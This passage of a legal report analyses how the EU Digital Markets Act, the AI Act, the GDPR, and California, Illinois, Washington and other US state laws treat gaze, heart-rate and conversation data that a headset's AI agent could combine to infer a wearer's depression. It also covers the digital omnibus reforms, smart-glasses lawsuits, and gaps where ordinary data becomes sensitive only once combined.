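The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts combining personal data, whether or not the result is sensitive. It applies to the largest platform companies, including Meta, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. Without a user's consent, they may not combine personal data from a listed service, such as Facebook, with data from their other services. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because the choice it gave users between paying and accepting personalised adverts did not meet this requirement.

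Meta would therefore need consent to combine someone's Facebook activity with their gaze data. But the Commission listed no virtual assistants when it first named these companies' services in 2023. If a headset's agent isn't a listed service, combining its transcripts with gaze data from the same headset may fall outside the rule.

In December 2020, Germany's competition authority opened a case over Meta's requirement that people use a Facebook account with its Oculus headsets. In November 2022, it announced that buyers could use the headsets without one. The case made it easier for wearers to keep their headset separate from their social media profile, but it did not cover what data Meta could combine within the headset account.

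### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because the data need not identify anyone. The definition covers data on physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics, so measurements of gaze and heart rate should qualify.

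The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, but a system that infers emotions from text alone falls outside the ban, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. A model that read only the wearer's transcript would therefore not be covered. Adding their heart rate would probably bring it under the ban, so in this case combining the data gives the wearer more protection.

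It is less clear whether depression counts as an emotion. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices treat a system for detecting depression or burnout among employees as banned. But the ban covers sadness and excludes physical states such as fatigue and pain, as Freshfields explains, so a company might argue that it was detecting poor sleep or an illness.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Employers already have emotion recognition tools to choose from, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists headsets among the wearables that measure signs of emotion such as heart rate variability. An employer who trains staff in virtual reality could not use the depression model on them just to see how they were coping.

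For the wearer at home, the Act requires a notice instead. Since 2 August 2026, a company that uses emotion recognition has had to inform the people exposed to it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* gives a wearable that infers mood as an example, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. The same duty applies to biometric categorisation, which uses biometric data to sort people into groups, such as by age or gender. The Act bans some categorisation, including inferring a person's religion or sexual orientation, but its list of banned inferences does not include health.

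In its guidelines on these notices, the European Commission (2026) suggests a pop-up before a computer game starts, warning players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The notice must come no later than the first exposure. It is also required when the data is analysed later, so a company could not avoid it by storing speech and gaze data and combining them a month afterwards.

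The AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the system is running or what else the company does with the data. The message "this app detects emotions" could satisfy the Act without mentioning the conversation, although the GDPR would separately require the company to explain its purposes. The European Commission says that giving notice does not make the emotion recognition lawful. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise notes that a system outside the Act's bans may still be illegal under the GDPR.

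### What the digital omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI is now law, but the part on the GDPR is not.

The AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk wherever it doesn't ban it. The duties of providers of high-risk systems include managing risks, checking the quality of their data and allowing for human oversight. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, mainly because technical standards were late. The delay does not affect the notices, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out.

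Some systems could avoid the high-risk rules for much longer. Those already on the market before the new date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, unless public authorities are meant to use them. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a mood-detecting headset in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements. However, frequent software updates might count as significant changes and end the exemption.

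The Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. A developer holding a gaze log with no names in it might then argue that the GDPR did not apply, even if the headset's maker could identify the wearer. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads one of them, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

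The member states also rejected it. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the present definition, as announced in the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position would also permit some use of sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. That could matter for a company that wants to use remarks about sleep or migraines to label sensor data.

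Parliament had not agreed its own position by 22 October, and final negotiations cannot start until it does. A month later, a coalition of civil society groups, unions, researchers and companies was still trying to influence the outcome, arguing in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) that the proposals would weaken data protection and create more legal uncertainty. The proposals have not been adopted, so the existing GDPR still applies in December 2026.

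### California

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it would not usually apply to a headset maker that guesses a wearer has depression. The wearer's rights depend largely on which state they live in.

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences about someone's psychological trends, behaviour and attitudes as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. VR ProfiLens, by Jarin and colleagues, draws on this definition for its list of traits. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask for their data are generally entitled to see such inferences, even if the company generated them itself. The wearer could therefore ask the company whether it had recorded them as probably depressed.

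The depression estimate is probably also sensitive information, a category that includes personal information a company collects and analyses about someone's health. But the protection is weaker than in the EU because the company generally doesn't need permission in advance. It must disclose what it does, keep its use of the data reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and let the wearer limit the use of sensitive information. The right to limit use applies only when the company uses the information to infer characteristics, as the depression model does. A wearer who doesn't know about the model is unlikely to exercise this right.

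Rules that took effect in January 2026 also require companies to assess the risks of processing sensitive information, though companies have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before the rules did. The Act applies only to companies above certain thresholds, such as handling the data of 100,000 Californians, so a small developer with a popular cooking app might be exempt.

### Illinois and Washington

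Illinois has the best-known biometric privacy law in the United States because people can sue under it for $1,000 or $5,000. Companies must get a written release before they collect a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The law does not list gaze direction, head movement or heart rate, so a recording of someone's movement is probably not a biometric identifier under it, even though movement can identify a person.

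Some headset functions come closer to what the law calls a "scan". A camera that tracks the eyes also films the iris, and hand tracking measures the positions of the finger joints. Whether either counts may depend on whether the result can identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that numerical descriptions of faces fell outside the law because they could not be used to identify people. Software that recognises faces is a much clearer case. According to AV Club, the families suing Meta over such software for its glasses live in Illinois and California.

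Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, fits the depression example better than any other US law considered so far. It covers vital signs, such as heart rate, and health information that a company derives from data unrelated to health, including by machine learning. In an example from the state attorney general's guidance, a shop calculates a "pregnancy prediction score" from purchases, and the score is health data even if the purchases are ordinary.

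The company would need the wearer's consent to collect such data unless the collection was necessary for something the wearer had requested. Sharing the estimate would need separate consent, and selling it would need a signed authorisation. People can sue under the law, but it does not protect them as employees.

### Laws on neural data and companion chatbots

Several states have added protections for neural data, which comes from measuring the nervous system, but these laws would probably not cover the depression estimate. California excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. Montana's law goes further and excludes the physical effects of brain activity, listing pupil dilation and breathing rate as examples. Connecticut's definition, which took effect in July 2026, covers only the central nervous system. Colorado covers the wider nervous system but protects such data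 only when a company uses or intends to use it for identification.

Meta's wristband measures muscles controlled by nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, so its readings might count as neural data in California but not in Connecticut. In some states, a company that inferred depression from a brain sensor would face rules that would not apply if it made the same inference from gaze.

Companion chatbot laws regulate the conversation but not the headset's sensors. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to software. The laws probably cover an agent that remembers the wearer and asks about their feelings, but may not cover one that only answers cooking questions.

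These laws could even encourage operators to look for signs of distress, since operators must respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The laws neither require nor forbid using gaze or heart data for this.

| Law | Gaze and heart data | The depression estimate | What the company needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Personal; also health data if used to assess health | Health data | Usually explicit consent |
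| EU AI Act | Biometric data | Probably emotion recognition | Notice at home; banned at work and in education, with exceptions |
| California privacy law | Personal | Probably sensitive | Disclosure and a way to limit use |
| Illinois biometric law | Probably not covered | Not covered | A written release only for listed scans |
| Washington health data law | Heart data covered; gaze covered if used to infer health | Covered | Consent, unless necessary for a requested service |
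| State neural data laws | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on the state |

### Lawsuits over smart glasses

The reported US lawsuits over smart glasses concern recordings and how Meta used them. None appears to concern combining conversations with gaze or motion data. In one suit, which now includes bystanders, dozens of consumers allege that Meta secretly stored private videos to train its AI, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

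*New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a complaint that combines wiretapping and product defect claims. Wiretapping laws protect communications from interception, so they fit the allegation that the glasses recorded people when nobody had said the trigger words better than they fit the depression example, in which the wearer chose to speak to the agent. They also don't naturally cover gaze or heart data, which is not a communication. Product defect claims might be more flexible, but courts have not yet decided whether they can be used for privacy harms.

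### When ordinary data becomes sensitive

A law that sorts data by type may not cover a sensitive fact that appears only when someone combines two ordinary records. In the soup tin example, neither the transcript nor the gaze log looks like health data. A company could give each to a different partner without thinking it had shared anything sensitive, and another company that obtained both could work out the wearer's diet.

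Brittan Heller, a lawyer who studies immersive technology, identified a similar gap in *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep* (2020). Biometric laws mostly protect data that shows who someone is, but headsets can also record what a person responds to. Heller proposed a legal category, "biometric psychography", for bodily data that reveals someone's interests. That category would cover the gaze and heart data in the depression example, but not the remark about sleep.

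Defenders of existing law can reply that it already covers the result. The third company would be processing health data under the GDPR as soon as it made the inference, and Washington's law would cover it too. The regulators' 2015 advice also covers sensor data before anyone has combined it, if the company holding it could use it with other data to assess health. This argument is strong in the EU and Washington but weaker in states that protect only listed types of data.

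Even the broad definitions may miss an inference that the company never records. Suppose an advertising model learns that people who talk to their headset late at night and look around slowly tend to buy sleeping aids. It shows them adverts for sleeping aids without producing a score for depression. Washington's law covers information that a company processes to associate a person with health data, but the company could argue that it was only predicting purchases. A European regulator would have a better case, but would first have to find out what the model was using. A wearer who asked for their data would receive no entry for depression because none existed.

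Broad definitions can also cover too much. If every record that might reveal illness counts as health data, then almost any gaze log qualifies, including one that an agent needs for two seconds to identify a tin. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that the line between sensitive and ordinary data is unworkable because sensitive facts can be inferred from ordinary data. He would regulate according to how companies use data and the harm or risk that results.

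Some EU law already works this way. The workplace ban on emotion recognition applies even if employees consent. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show adverts based on profiling with special category data, regardless of consent. The AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Rosenberg's proposed ban on feedback loops would go further, because it would apply even without such harm, for example when the only result was that someone bought a car.

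Regulators in the United States and Britain have also considered how data could harm people, not just what type of data it is. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, included characteristic movements in its description of biometric information and warned companies to assess foreseeable harms before collecting it. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warned in 2022 that emotion analysis using gaze tracking, heartbeats and facial movements was immature and could discriminate against people.

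Rules on how companies use data are hard to enforce, as are permissions based on what an app may infer, because outsiders cannot see what a company's server calculates. A regulator would need access to the company's models and records. A stricter rule on collection would be easier to enforce, but it would also deny gaze data to agents that use it only to answer the wearer's question.
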